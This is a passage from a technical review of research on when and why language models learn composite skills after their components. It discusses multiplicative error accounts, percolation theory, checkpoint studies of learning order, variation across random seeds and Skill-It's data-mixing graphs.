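The components reach 80% at 80 billion tokens, while the composite of two passes 80% at 160 billion and the composite of five at 320 billion. Multiplication also makes the composites improve more suddenly. Between 10 and 20 billion tokens, each component gains 20 points, but the composite of five gains almost nothing. Between 80 and 160 billion, each component gains only 12 points, but the composite of five gains 33.

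When the components are learned at different rates, the composite appears when the slowest one is learned. If four of five components are at 99% and the fifth jumps from 5% to 95%, the composite jumps from 5% to 91%. A composite skill may therefore appear suddenly even if only one of its components did.

Multiplying the component accuracies gives the exact composite accuracy only if errors are independent. If two components have accuracies a and b, the composite's accuracy can be as high as the smaller of the two, when the model makes both errors on the same words, and as low as a + b − 1, when it never makes both errors on the same word. For two components at 80%, the range is 60% to 80%. This assumes that the model does each component as well inside the composite as in a separate test, and that any wrong step makes the final answer wrong. The second assumption fails in parity tasks, where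 two wrong steps cancel out.

The lower limit is useful for detecting other causes of delay. Here is the "RUNNING" example from the beginning of the report again, with invented accuracies for capitals added:

| Tokens read (billions) | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "run" to "running" | 4% | 31% | 58% | 83% | 94% |
| Putting a word into capitals | 30% | 60% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
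| Product of the two | 1% | 19% | 46% | 79% | 93% |
| "run" to "RUNNING", as measured | 0% | 3% | 12% | 47% | 86% |

With a threshold of 50%, the model acquires both components by 80 billion tokens. The product of their accuracies passes the threshold at 160 billion, but the composite passes it only at 320 billion, so multiplication explains only part of the delay. At 160 billion tokens, if the model did both components as well inside the composite as it does separately and always combined them correctly, it would score at least 83 + 95 − 100 = 78%, however the errors overlapped. It scores 47%, so either it does a component less well inside the composite, or it fails to combine the two.

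### Multiplicative emergence

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, proposed that multiplication partly explains why some abilities of large networks seem to appear suddenly. They trained diffusion models, a type of image generator, to draw circles or triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training images covered only some of the eight combinations.

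The model first learned to draw the combinations it had trained on. It took about 20 passes through the data to learn combinations that differed from the nearest training example in one attribute, and about 40 to learn the small blue triangle, which differed in two. Separate classifiers scored the shape, colour and size of each drawing. The sum of their scores rose smoothly, while the product rose suddenly.

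Accuracy behaved like a product because the researchers had defined it as one. Part of the jump came from a single component, colour, which the model was slow to master. The more informative result is that the model eventually drew combinations missing from its training data.

Okawa and colleagues also give a simple model of the delay. Each of n abilities has a probability p of being learned in any one step, independently of the others, and the network never forgets it. The probability that the network has all n after t steps is

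P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ.

If p is 1%, a single ability takes 69 steps to reach an even chance. Two abilities take 123 steps, four take 183 and eight take 248. The theory therefore implies that composites come after their components, and larger composites after smaller ones. But doubling the number of components adds only about 60 steps. If a composite of two equally hard components takes ten times as long as either, something other than multiplication must be delaying it.

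### Learning to combine

Before concluding that a model fails to combine two skills, researchers have to check that it has learned each one. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) includes an analysis restricted to pairs in which the model reached 90% on both skills. If the tests are comparable, component errors alone cannot push the composite score below 80% for these pairs.

Zhao, Kaur and colleagues found a much larger gap in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024). They used the Skill-Mix task described earlier, in which a text earns full marks only if it shows every requested skill, stays on topic, makes sense and keeps to a length limit. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, a model with 13 billion weights, on good examples written by GPT-4. The table shows the share of texts that earned full marks on literary and rhetorical skills.

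| Fine-tuning examples | One skill | Two skills | Three skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 17% | 2% |
| Single skills | 87% | 15% | 0% |
| Single skills and pairs | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| Single skills, pairs and triples | 89% | 51% | 24% |

After training on single skills, the model scored 87% on them. Multiplying the success rates gives an expected score of 0.87² = 76% for a pair, but the model scored 15%, no better than before the training. Adding pairs to the training data raised the pair score to 50% and barely changed the single-skill score. The 76% is a demanding comparison because the model has to fit both skills into one sentence, the same space it gets for a single skill. Even so, improvement on single skills did not raise the pair score until the model was trained on examples that combined them.

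The training pairs contained only literary and rhetorical skills, but the model's success on pairs of other skills, such as logic and common sense, also rose, from 43% to 75%. The model may have learned a general way of combining two ideas, or just what a good answer looks like.

A model may also fail to identify a task as a composite. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with examples in the prompt, which leave the weights unchanged. One symbol meant "replace each word with its opposite", another meant "swap the two words", and the question used both. Accuracy rose with more examples of the composite but usually fell with more examples of the simple tasks. For one Llama model with 13 billion weights, average accuracy fell by 7.5% when the number of examples of each simple task rose from 2 to 30. A common error was to do only one of the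 two tasks.

### Training on parts and training on wholes

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly compares the two kinds of training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. The problems involved data structures, such as lists and trees, which organise data in a program. A component problem required one operation, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, to get [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composite problem required a series of operations, and the model earned the reward only if the final state was right.

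The main model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct. One copy trained only on component problems and another only on composite ones. Each trained for 30 steps, with 128 problems per step and five attempts at each problem. A problem's length is the size of its starting structure and, for composites, also the number of operations. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and test problems had lengths up to 30.

| Composite task | Trained on components | Trained on composites |
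|---|---|---|
| Repeated insertions | Slight improvement | Clear improvement |
| Insertions and deletions mixed | Little or no improvement | Clear improvement |
| Building a segment tree | Little improvement, soon near zero on longer lists | Much better, but also falls sharply with length |

Training on composites also improved or preserved performance on the components. Two other models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, showed the same asymmetry on mixed operations, as did a small pilot experiment on calling software tools.

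The segment tree result is weaker evidence that combining is a separate skill than it seems, because differences in component accuracy too small to notice could produce much of the gap. To build a segment tree, a model repeatedly splits a list in half and then merges summaries of the halves. Every model was almost perfect on the components, but small error rates compound over many operations. By the procedure that He and colleagues describe, a list of n numbers takes 5n − 3 operations, or 147 for 30 numbers. If errors are independent, 98% accuracy per operation gives the right tree 5% of the time, and 99.5% gives it 48% of the time.

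The two copies also had unequal amounts of practice. They trained for the same number of steps, but in the insertion and deletion tasks each composite problem contained 5 to 10 operations, while each component problem contained only one. A fairer comparison would match the number of operations.

Better evidence that combining skills is difficult comes from problems that switch between insertion and deletion. As the number of switches grew, the copy trained on components did hardly better than the original model. It had practised both operations, but had never applied one to the result of the other.

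He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a bound:

probability of failure on the composite ≤ C × ε.

Here ε is the error rate on component problems, and C depends on how well those problems cover the situations that arise inside the composite. C is at least as large as the number of steps, and larger if the composite leads to situations that component training rarely includes. For example, a model might insert a number into a list correctly unless the list already has 19 items. It would score 95% on component tests that use lists of 0 to 19 items equally often, but it would fail every time it had to insert 20 numbers one after another into an empty list. The failure comes from a component in a situation that the composite always reaches, not from combining the steps.

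These results do not conflict with *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, in which models that had first trained on components gained more from later practice at composites. Learning the components can make that practice more effective without replacing it. In work by Ye et al. on multi-step reasoning, cited by He et al., training on single steps mainly sped up learning of the composite and did not determine whether the model learned it. In the terms used here, the single steps were facilitating skills.

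### Lower loss and new combinations

Most combinations of skills never occur in a training set, so models cannot have learned to handle them by practising each one. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, try to derive this ability from falling loss. They divide text into short passages that each require several skills. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", for example, working out who "they" are takes grammar, an understanding of causes and some knowledge of demonstrations.

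They draw a line from each passage to every skill it requires and call the diagram a skill graph. The lines never run from one skill to another, so it is not a graph of prerequisites. The theory makes three main assumptions:

1. Each passage requires k skills, drawn independently at random, and there are far more passages than skills.
2. Multiple-choice questions can test whether a model understands a passage, and its loss on them closely tracks its excess loss on ordinary text.
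3. Excess loss falls as a power law as models and datasets grow, roughly halving with each tenfold increase in both.

Suppose that a model fails on a share θ of passages. The theory lets these be any passages at all, including the set that would do most damage to particular skills. But each passage draws its skills at random, so no set of that size can hit many skills much harder than average. At least a share 1 − α of the skills have a failure rate of at most βθ whenever

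H(θ) < kθ × D(αβ, α),

where

H(θ) = −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ)

D(x, α) = x log(x/α) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − α)).

H reflects the number of ways to choose the failed passages, and D reflects how unlikely it is that one such choice involves a given group of skills β times as often as average. If a model fails on 10% of passages and each requires eight skills, the formula guarantees that at least 80% of skills have a failure rate of about 31% or less. With 16 skills per passage, the figure falls to about 24%, so the guarantee is stronger when text requires more skills.

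To extend their guarantee from single skills to combinations, Arora and Goyal join passages two at a time. A joined passage requires 2k random skills, which can be treated as k random pairs, and the model fails on it if it fails on either half. This can double the failure rate. Halving the model's excess loss cancels the doubling, so the guarantee then covers pairs. By this argument, each tenfold increase in scale doubles the size of the skill combinations the guarantee covers, from single skills to pairs, then to sets of four and eight.

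Their illustration assumes 10,000 skills and a model that handles them well one at a time after training on 10 billion tokens. A larger model trained on 10 trillion tokens would handle most combinations of eight skills. There are about 10³² ordered combinations of eight, far too many for the training text to contain most of them.

This argument relies heavily on the scaling law. Unseen text contains many new combinations of skills, so a model with low loss on unseen text must already handle many of them. The theory also implies that this competence must extend across most skills and combinations, but it doesn't explain how training produces that competence.

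The theory also implies very little about learning order. Its guarantee of competence covers single skills before pairs, and frequent skills before rare ones, but it is only a lower bound, so a model may be good at a pair much sooner than guaranteed. The theory relates competence to loss but doesn't describe the course of training. No skill in it affects the learning of another, so its conclusions don't depend on whether any skill has a prerequisite.

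### Skill-Mix as a test

Yu and colleagues built Skill-Mix partly to test this theory. They drew from 101 skills and 100 topics and limited each text to one sentence fewer than the number of skills. The results below are for GPT-4, the strongest of the ten models they tested in 2023, and were also graded by GPT-4. The last column gives the product rule's prediction, which is the share of skills shown raised to the power of the number of skills.

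| Skills requested | Full marks | Average share of skills shown | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| 3 | 68% | 88% | 68% |
| 4 | 52% | 88% | 60% |
| 5 | 36% | 86% | 47% |
| 6 | 29% | 84% | 35% |

The comparison is approximate, because each figure takes the best of three attempts and a text that breaks another rule gets no credit for its skills. Still, multiplication accounts for most of the fall from 94% to 29%. It does not explain why the share of skills shown fell from 96% to 84%, or why it fell further in GPT-3.5-turbo, from 75% with two skills to 51% with five. The models performed each skill less well when they had to include more of them.

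Larger models should handle larger combinations of skills, and the results loosely fit this prediction. LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters earned full marks on pairs of skills 5%, 22% and 28% of the time, respectively. On triples, all three earned full marks 5% of the time or less, which is too low to rank them.

Yu and colleagues also estimated how many of GPT-4's successes could have come from memory. They removed the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill that GPT-4 mentioned by name. From the frequency of the remaining skills and topics, they calculated that a large training corpus would contain at most about 7% of the five-skill combinations and 0.1% of the six-skill ones. GPT-4 earned full marks on 12% of the five-skill combinations and 8% of the six-skill ones, so at least a third of its five-skill successes and nearly all of its six-skill successes must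 have been new combinations. The estimate depends on skills occurring independently in text, which the researchers checked only for pairs. It supports the prediction that models can combine skills in new ways, but doesn't show when in training they learn to do so.

### Percolation

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2025) describes how the ability to form new combinations appears when separate pieces of knowledge link up. The researchers trained a small transformer on an artificial language with 900 entities, such as "man" and "telephone", and 18,000 properties, such as "tall" and "walk". The entities and properties were divided into ten classes, and a sentence could combine an entity only with a property from the same class. The transformer also had to unscramble sentences and write sentences containing given words.

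The network learned the grammar within about 100 steps. At about 1,000 steps, just as its grammar first reached its best level, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together. Its performance on unscrambling and on writing with given words jumped soon afterwards. It took much longer to learn which descriptions fit which entities, and it improved more gradually. It eventually scored 30–35% on this, while memorising the pairs it had seen would have given at most 20%, so it must have inferred some of the rest.

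Suppose the training text has shown that a man can walk, a lawyer can walk and a man can be tall. The chain lawyer–walk–man–tall suggests that a lawyer can be tall too. The percolation model explains this inference by treating every pair seen so far as a line. At first the lines form small separate clusters, so few such chains exist.

Let p be the share of possible pairs seen, E the number of entities and K the number of properties. An entity has about pK lines to properties, and each of those has about pE lines to entities. Going from entities to properties and back therefore multiplies the number reached by about p²EK. Below 1 the chains die out, and above 1 they spread through much of the graph. The threshold is

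p = 1 / √(EK).

With 90 entities and 1,800 properties, the size of one class in the experiment, this is about 400 pairs out of 162,000.

The suddenness here does not come from multiplying accuracies. The theory implies that a model learns many individual pairs before it can infer unseen ones, but no particular pair is a strict prerequisite, because other pairs can complete the chains. The theory also does not predict that the network would learn grammar before the constraints on verbs. Lubana and colleagues observed that order but did not withhold the grammar to test whether learning the constraints depended on it.

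Lubana and colleagues tested the threshold by changing the number of descriptive properties, K. The theory predicts that the time of the transition grows in proportion to √K, so four times as many properties should double it. The curves for matching descriptions to entities followed this rule, while the time needed to learn the constraints on verbs hardly changed. Unscrambling sentences that contain descriptions was delayed much more, in proportion to K^1.5, or eightfold for four times as many properties. If the network could unscramble these sentences as soon as it learned which descriptions fit, the two delays should have grown at the same rate. Lubana and colleagues leave the difference unexplained, but suggest that the network still has to learn how to use what it knows about grammar and descriptions to unscramble a sentence.

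## What released checkpoints show

Most of the experiments so far used small networks and artificial tasks. To study models trained on ordinary text, researchers can use released checkpoints. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu and colleagues use them to test the implicit curriculum hypothesis. It holds that language models learn skills in a stable order that is similar across models, and that they learn composite skills after their components.

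The hypothesis concerns tasks that are composite by design. Liu and colleagues say they are not claiming any particular dependency inside a model. But in their conclusion they go further and describe skills as emerging "in a stable order driven by concrete compositions". The order could be stable without composition driving it, so the claim that it is stable and the claim that composition drives it need separate evidence.

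### Tasks, models and results

The 53 simple tasks include copying a string of letters, naming a country's capital, two-step arithmetic, working out who "she" refers to, and vocabulary questions from a set of psychological tests published in 1976. The 38 composites chain simple tasks together:

| Composite | Input | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plural, then capitals | child | CHILDREN |
| English to French, then capitals | hello | BONJOUR |
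| English to French, then first letter | hello | b |
| Gerund, then reversed | run | gninnur |

The paper lists nine models with between 410 million and 13 billion weights: three OLMo 2 models, one OLMo 3 model, three Pythia models, Amber, and Crystal. Its main table of correlations adds a fourth Pythia model, so the headline average covers 45 pairs of models, while the appendix compares only the 36 pairs among the original nine. The paper describes 91 tasks, but the appendix compares between 93 and 107 per pair, apparently because the researchers also ran some tasks that are missing from the main list. These discrepancies are too small to affect the main results.

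Liu and colleagues sampled about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens of training. They report a spacing of roughly 20 billion tokens, but 20 checkpoints over a trillion tokens are 50 billion apart. The Pythia models trained on only 300 billion tokens, so their checkpoints can be closer together.

With an 80% accuracy threshold, the rank correlation between two models' learning orders ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. The models learned copying and simple pronoun questions first, then changing letter case, then plurals and gerunds, then translation. They learned harder reasoning tasks and many of the composites last or not at all.

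The researchers also report 76 comparisons between a composite and its components. In 54 of them, the composite came no earlier than either component. In 19 it came before one component but not the other, and in three it came before both.

### Thresholds and tasks that no model learns

The agreement between models depends heavily on how the researchers define acquisition. The appendix compares four definitions across the 36 pairs:

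| A skill counts as acquired when accuracy passes | Mean ρ | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80%, at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Half of the model's best score on the task | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's best score on the task | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that relative thresholds give misleading dates for when weak models learn a skill. A model whose best score on a task is 10% reaches half of that score at 5%, when it can hardly do the task. This is a good reason to prefer fixed thresholds, though they also have a problem.

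Tasks that a model never learns tie for last place. Suppose two models learn the same five of ten tasks and never learn the other five. The five failed tasks share ranks 6 to 10, so each gets the average rank of 8.

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank in model A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 each |
| Rank in model B | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 each |

For the five tasks that the models learned, the squared differences add up to 20 and ρ is exactly 0. Over all ten tasks ρ is 0.86, because the models learned the same five tasks and failed the same five. Shared failures raise ρ less when they make up a smaller share of the tasks, but the effect is still large. If two models failed the same 20 tasks out of 100 and learned the other 80 in unrelated orders, ρ would be about 0.48.

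Failures of this kind are common in the study. Twelve of the 38 composites require the model to write a word backwards, and scores on these usually stayed at 0 throughout training. The paper's very small p-values rule out that the two rankings are unrelated, but shared failures alone would be enough to produce such values. A correlation restricted to tasks that both models learned would be a much better measure of how similar their learning orders are.

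Small tests add noise to the dates. The test of two-step arithmetic has 20 questions, and a model whose true accuracy is 70% would score at least 80% on it about one time in four. Requiring a model to pass at three checkpoints in a row, as in the second row of the table, guards against this. The average correlation barely changes, so this noise does not explain why the models agree.

### Do composites follow their components?

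If models learned a composite skill and its two components in random order, without ties, the composite would come last in a third of cases, or about 25 of 76. The observed count of 54 is much higher, but several factors would raise it even if the skills did not depend on each other.

Ties count in favour of the hypothesis. About 100 tasks share at most 21 dates, one for each checkpoint and one for "never", so many must tie. If the model learned a composite task 30 billion tokens before its component, the pair still counts as a success as long as it learned both between the same two checkpoints.

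A composite that a model never learns can't come before its components, so it also counts as a success. Backwards writing accounts for 12 of the 38 composites. If it makes up the same share of the 76 comparisons, it would account for 24 of the 54 successes, leaving 30 successes in the other 52 comparisons, or 58%. The true figure may differ, because the paper does not break the 76 comparisons down by task or model.

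Composites are also delayed because errors multiply, as explained in the previous section, even if learning the components doesn't help the model learn the composites. The component tests don't always match what the composites need. The test of capitals uses single letters, such as "b" to "B", while the composites need a whole word in capitals. If a model learns to capitalise whole words later than single letters, the composite will lag behind the test of its supposed component for that reason alone.

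The 22 of 76 comparisons that break the pattern are more informative. In each, a model passed the threshold on a composite before passing it on at least one of its components. If the scores are reliable, those components, as tested, were not strict prerequisites.

All three cases in which the composite came before both components involve taking a first letter. In the paper's example of that component, the model has to give the first letter of "the cat went up the tree", whereas in the composites it has to give the first letter of a single word, which may be easier. Some of these composites also have a shortcut. Many French words begin with the same letter as their English equivalents, so a model that copies the first letter of the English word will often be right without translating.

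To find out whether components matter, researchers need to compare them with stand-ins, which are unrelated tasks that are needed equally often in the training text and reach the same final accuracy. For "run" to "RUNNING", they could replace the component "run" to "running" with a task such as naming a country's currency. They would then count how often composites are learned after their stand-ins, using the same checkpoints and the same rule for ties. If composites followed stand-ins in 53 of 76 comparisons, the original count of 54 would be no evidence that components matter. If they followed stand-ins in only 30, it would be much harder to explain the order by frequency or general difficulty.

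Liu and colleagues do not control for frequency in this way. Researchers could do this, at least for models with public training data, but they would first have to decide which passages require each computation. To allow for multiplying errors, they would also have to compare each composite's accuracy with the product of its components' accuracies, as in the previous section.

### Predicting one skill's curve from others

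Liu and colleagues also tested whether tasks that look similar inside a model have similar learning curves. For each task, they recorded the model's internal activity just before it began to answer and averaged this over the questions it got right. This average is a list of numbers called a function vector. They then left out one composite task at a time and predicted its whole accuracy curve from the curves of the other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar vectors.

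This worked fairly well for the 26 composites left after excluding those whose scores hardly changed. The average R² for a model ranged from 0.68 to 0.84. R² here is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, so 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. Predicted accuracy differed from actual accuracy by an average of 7 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model.

When the researchers used only simple tasks to make the predictions, the error grew in all nine models, from an average of about 11 points to 24. R² fell much less, from about 0.75 to 0.69, and rose slightly in two models. R² here is a squared correlation, so it doesn't depend on the height of a curve. The simple tasks therefore predicted when a composite would improve almost as well as before, but were much worse at predicting how accurate the model would be. Liu and colleagues call this a composition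 bottleneck. It could be expected either if errors multiply or if the model has to learn how to combine the components.

Predictions that use all tasks are better because the remaining tasks include close relatives of the left-out task. When the left-out task is "hello" to "BONJOUR", for example, the remaining tasks include "HELLO" to "bonjour" and "hello" to "HOLA", which are not components of it. Under any of the three explanations, we would expect such similar tasks to have similar curves, so the method adds little evidence for prerequisites, though it could still help developers monitor a training run. Most accuracy curves also rise during training, so an R² of 0.75 means more if it is clearly higher than the R² of a prediction from the average curve of all the other composites.

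### What a shared order can show

If ten models learn skills in nearly the same order, that order is probably not an accident of one training run. But explanations based on frequency and complexity also predict a shared order, as in the "run" to "RUNNING" example at the start.

Amber and Crystal provide a partial test of the frequency explanation because their developers used very different mixtures of data. Amber was trained mainly on natural language, while Crystal's data contained much more code. The correlation between their learning orders was still 0.87, so the order changed little despite a large change in the data. This does not rule out the frequency explanation, which depends only on how often the model needs each skill. Adding code could change the amount of English text without changing which English skills are most common.

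A sharper test would use skills whose relative frequency reverses between the two datasets. Code contains many all-capital names, so capitals might be more common than translation in Crystal's data and less common in Amber's. If both models still learned the two skills in the same order, frequency could not be the main reason for that order. But the result would support complexity as an explanation as much as prerequisites, unless the researchers also varied what the models had already learned.

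### Learning mathematics in school order

School curricula list mathematical skills in an order that teachers consider sensible. In *MathCAMPS*, Mishra, Poesia and colleagues (2024) created problems for 44 skills, from kindergarten to eighth grade, in the Common Core, a curriculum that most US states have adopted. A program generated each problem in symbols, and GPT-4 turned it into words. To catch mistakes, GPT-4 then translated the words back into symbols, and the researchers discarded the problem if the answer had changed. Because the problems were new, models were unlikely to have memorised the answers.

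The researchers tested checkpoints of the Pythia model with 12 billion weights. After 28,000 training steps, the model did best at adding and subtracting within 5, a kindergarten skill. By 57,000 steps, its best skills also included two kinds of first-grade word problem with numbers up to 20. About halfway through training, it became proficient at a sixth-grade skill, evaluating expressions with exponents, such as squares and cubes.

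Exponents are a clear exception to school order. The model learned them while most skills from second to fifth grade stayed below 30% accuracy, a level that only seven of the 44 skills reached by the end of training. It may have memorised common squares and cubes, or these short expressions may be easier to process than a story about shopping. Early in training the model often repeated the question, so part of its improvement came from learning to give an answer at all.

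A 2025 follow-up, *From next-token to mathematics*, looked at more models. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, the models learned mathematical skills in an order that correlated with the human curriculum, even though the training data was in random order. *Watching an LLM learn math skills* (2025), an article from Ai2, the institute that develops the OLMo models, reports that simple arithmetic came first and algebra later.

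The data came in random order, so nobody taught the models arithmetic before algebra. But this does not separate the three explanations, because school curricula start with skills that are easy, widely useful, or built on by later ones. Small sums are simpler than systems of equations, surely more common in ordinary text, and useful for solving those systems.

Finished models also differ in ways that a single fixed order would not allow. If all models learned skills in the same sequence, the more advanced of any two would be at least as good at everything. Mishra and colleagues found one model ahead on every skill in only 23% of pairs. Many of the gaps are small and may be noise, but some are large. Phi-2 and Gemma 7B had almost the same overall accuracy, 63% and 62%, but phi-2 scored 90% on comparing fractions and Gemma scored 19%. On a skill involving multi-digit arithmetic, Gemma scored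 94% and phi-2 scored 22%. Neither skill is a strict prerequisite of the other across models, since each model had one while largely lacking the other.

School order may also be a poor guide to how a model learns and performs a single skill. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to add, and the models learned the thousands digit before the units, the reverse of the order taught at school. Their paper also cites work which found that trained language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" that work in parallel, rather than with a single algorithm. A model could therefore learn addition before algebra, as a child does, without using the child's method for either.

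### Variation between training runs

Each model in the implicit curriculum study comes from a single training run. Another run of the same model can use a different random seed, a number that determines the initial weights and usually the order of the training data. Comparing runs with different seeds shows how much of a learning order is due to chance. It also gives researchers natural variation in when a model learns each skill, while the task, model size and overall dataset stay the same.

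An early example is *Language acquisition* (2023), which trained 48 copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and tested them throughout training with 96 sets of questions. The copies tended to learn linguistic skills in a systematic order.

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released a larger set of public checkpoints in *PolyPythias*. They trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine new seeds each, making ten runs per size with the originals. Each run has 154 checkpoints. After the first thousand steps, these are about 2 billion tokens apart, far closer together than in the implicit curriculum study.

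Average performance and the main phases of training were very similar across seeds, but individual answers were not. The researchers measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two runs agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. On two sets of science questions, kappa was about 0.7 near step 1,000, probably because all the runs began by choosing the same wrong answers, and it later settled at about 0.5. Agreement between models early in training therefore does not always mean that they share a skill.

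Two of the 50 runs, both of models with 410 million weights, had sudden spikes in loss and drops in performance. A disrupted run like this can delay many skills at once, which would make their acquisition times look related even if none of the skills helped another.

Random variation sometimes determines whether a model acquires a skill at all. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that models trained from different random seeds could fall into two separate groups by score, one succeeding at a task and the other failing. This happened in artificial tasks with longer inputs than those used in training, in multiple-choice questions and in grammar. If each model is trained only once, an apparent difference in learning order between a small and a large model could be due to chance.

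Such splits could help researchers find prerequisites. If 20 runs learn skill A and 20 do not, researchers can check which of them learn skill B. Several runs that clearly have B but not A would show that A is not strictly necessary for B. If B appeared only in runs that had A, that would be consistent with A being a prerequisite, although the runs that failed at A might be worse at everything.

### Does an early A predict an early B?

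Researchers can use the same idea when every run learns both skills. If A helps the model learn B, runs that acquire A unusually early should tend to acquire B early too. But some runs learn everything faster than others, so the comparison has to account for general progress. One way is to use background loss, the prediction error on text unrelated to either skill.

The table shows how many billions of tokens each of four invented runs of the same model took to reach a fixed level of background loss and to acquire three skills.

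| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background loss reaches the fixed level | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Copying a word | 53 | 57 | 67 | 83 |
| Putting a word into capitals | 69 | 85 | 84 | 102 |
| "run" to "RUNNING" | 136 | 162 | 148 | 174 |

Both copying and capitals seem to predict when the model will learn "RUNNING". The rank correlation is 0.8 for copying and 1 for capitals. To remove general progress, subtract the first row from each of the others:

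| Delay after the fixed level | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a word | 13 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Putting a word into capitals | 29 | 35 | 24 | 32 |
| "run" to "RUNNING" | 96 | 112 | 88 | 104 |

The correlation for copying falls to 0, so copying came early in the same runs as "RUNNING" only because those runs were faster in general. The correlation for capitals is still 1. Runs that learned capitals early relative to their general progress also learned "RUNNING" early, as we would expect if capitals were a facilitating skill.

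Subtraction is a crude adjustment because it assumes that a slow run is late by the same number of tokens on every skill. With more runs, researchers could estimate the adjustment for each skill separately. They would need more runs anyway, because four runs can match perfectly by chance one time in 24. With ten runs, as in *PolyPythias*, unrelated dates give a correlation above 0.65 or below −0.65 about one time in 20. A study of 91 tasks would have 4,095 pairs to check, and about 200 of them would pass that threshold by chance.

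The runs may also vary too little to be informative. Van der Wal and colleagues used statistics of the weights to divide each run into phases. In the models with 160 million weights, the first phase change came at step 2,000 in every run, so its timing can't predict differences between the runs. The researchers say that early changes may be too consistent across seeds to reveal how they relate to the formation of particular mechanisms, and that experiments that intervene in training may be necessary.

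A correlation that stays strong after the adjustment can still have a common cause. The seeds in *PolyPythias* change both the starting weights and the order of the data. A run that happened to be trained on many headlines early might learn capitals and "RUNNING" early for that reason, even if neither skill helped with the other. This would not show up in background loss, because the headlines need not improve predictions of other text. Researchers could keep the data order fixed and vary the starting weights, but some starting weights might favour both skills.

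A hidden component could have the same effect. A model that reads words as single tokens has to learn which letters each one contains before it can spell them in capitals, and that knowledge might help it with both tasks. The test format could also be responsible, because Liu and colleagues present their tasks through worked examples in the prompt, and a model that learns to follow such examples early in training could improve on many tasks at once.

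In all of these cases, the model learns A before B, learning A early predicts learning B early, and general progress does not explain the link, yet learning A does not help the model learn B. To rule out these cases, an experimenter has to change when the model learns A without changing the common cause, for example by removing A's examples from the training data.

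## Skill graphs estimated by training on pairs of skills

A simple way to test whether learning skill A helps a model learn skill B is to train two copies of the model for the same number of steps, one on B alone and the other on an equal mixture of A and B. If the second copy ends up better at B despite training on half as many examples of B, the examples of A must have helped.

In *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) base Skill-It, their method for choosing training data, on this comparison. They define a skill as a unit of behaviour with its own set of examples, where training on some of the examples lowers the average loss on the rest. A skill can be a task, such as writing questions in Spanish, or a whole data source, such as tax court rulings.

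An ordered skill set is a collection of skills with a skill graph. The graph has an arrow from A to B if the model needs no more data to reach a stated loss on B when trained on an equal mixture of A and B than when trained on B alone. The graph must contain at least one arrow but not every possible one.

### What an arrow means

The criterion tests whether another skill helps the model learn B, not whether that skill is strictly necessary. The graph therefore shows the same kind of arrow whether the model can also learn B by training on B alone or only by training on the mixture.

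The criterion is a demanding test of facilitation because A's examples count towards the total. Suppose a model needs 1,000 examples to learn B from B alone. The table shows three invented results for the equal mixture.

| Examples of B needed in the mixture | Total examples, including A | Arrow from A to B? |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 800 | Yes |
| 500 | 1,000 | Yes |
| 600 | 1,200 | No |

In the last row, A is a facilitating skill because it cuts the number of examples of B that the model needs by 40%, but the graph has no arrow from A to B. Chen and colleagues note that TaskWeb, another graph of language tasks, uses the looser criterion of whether extra data from A helps with B.

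The middle row has an arrow because equality is enough for one. In that case, an example of A helps as much as an example of B. We would expect this if someone split a single skill's examples into two groups at random. Each group would have an arrow to the other, although neither is a component of the other.

The definition therefore allows cycles, so the skills in an "ordered" skill set don't necessarily have an order. If A helps with B and B helps with A, the graph doesn't show which a model should learn first.

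### Reasoning chains, addition and Spanish questions

The LEGO task tests chains of reasoning. A model reads five statements in scrambled order. Each statement either sets a letter to 0 or 1 or makes it equal or opposite to another letter. For example, if r is 1, y is the opposite of r, and b is the opposite of y, then b is 1. Skill k is finding the value of the kth letter in the chain, so finding b is skill 3.

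Chen and colleagues started from GPT-Neo, a pretrained model with 125 million weights. When trained on an equal mixture of skills 1, 2 and 3, it reached a loss of 0.01 on skill 3 in 35.9% fewer training steps than when trained on skill 3 alone. Only a third of the mixture was skill 3, so the model needed about 21% as many examples of it. This is strong evidence that practice on skills 1 and 2 helps the model learn skill 3. Separate practice on them was not strictly necessary, since the model also reached the same loss from skill 3 alone.

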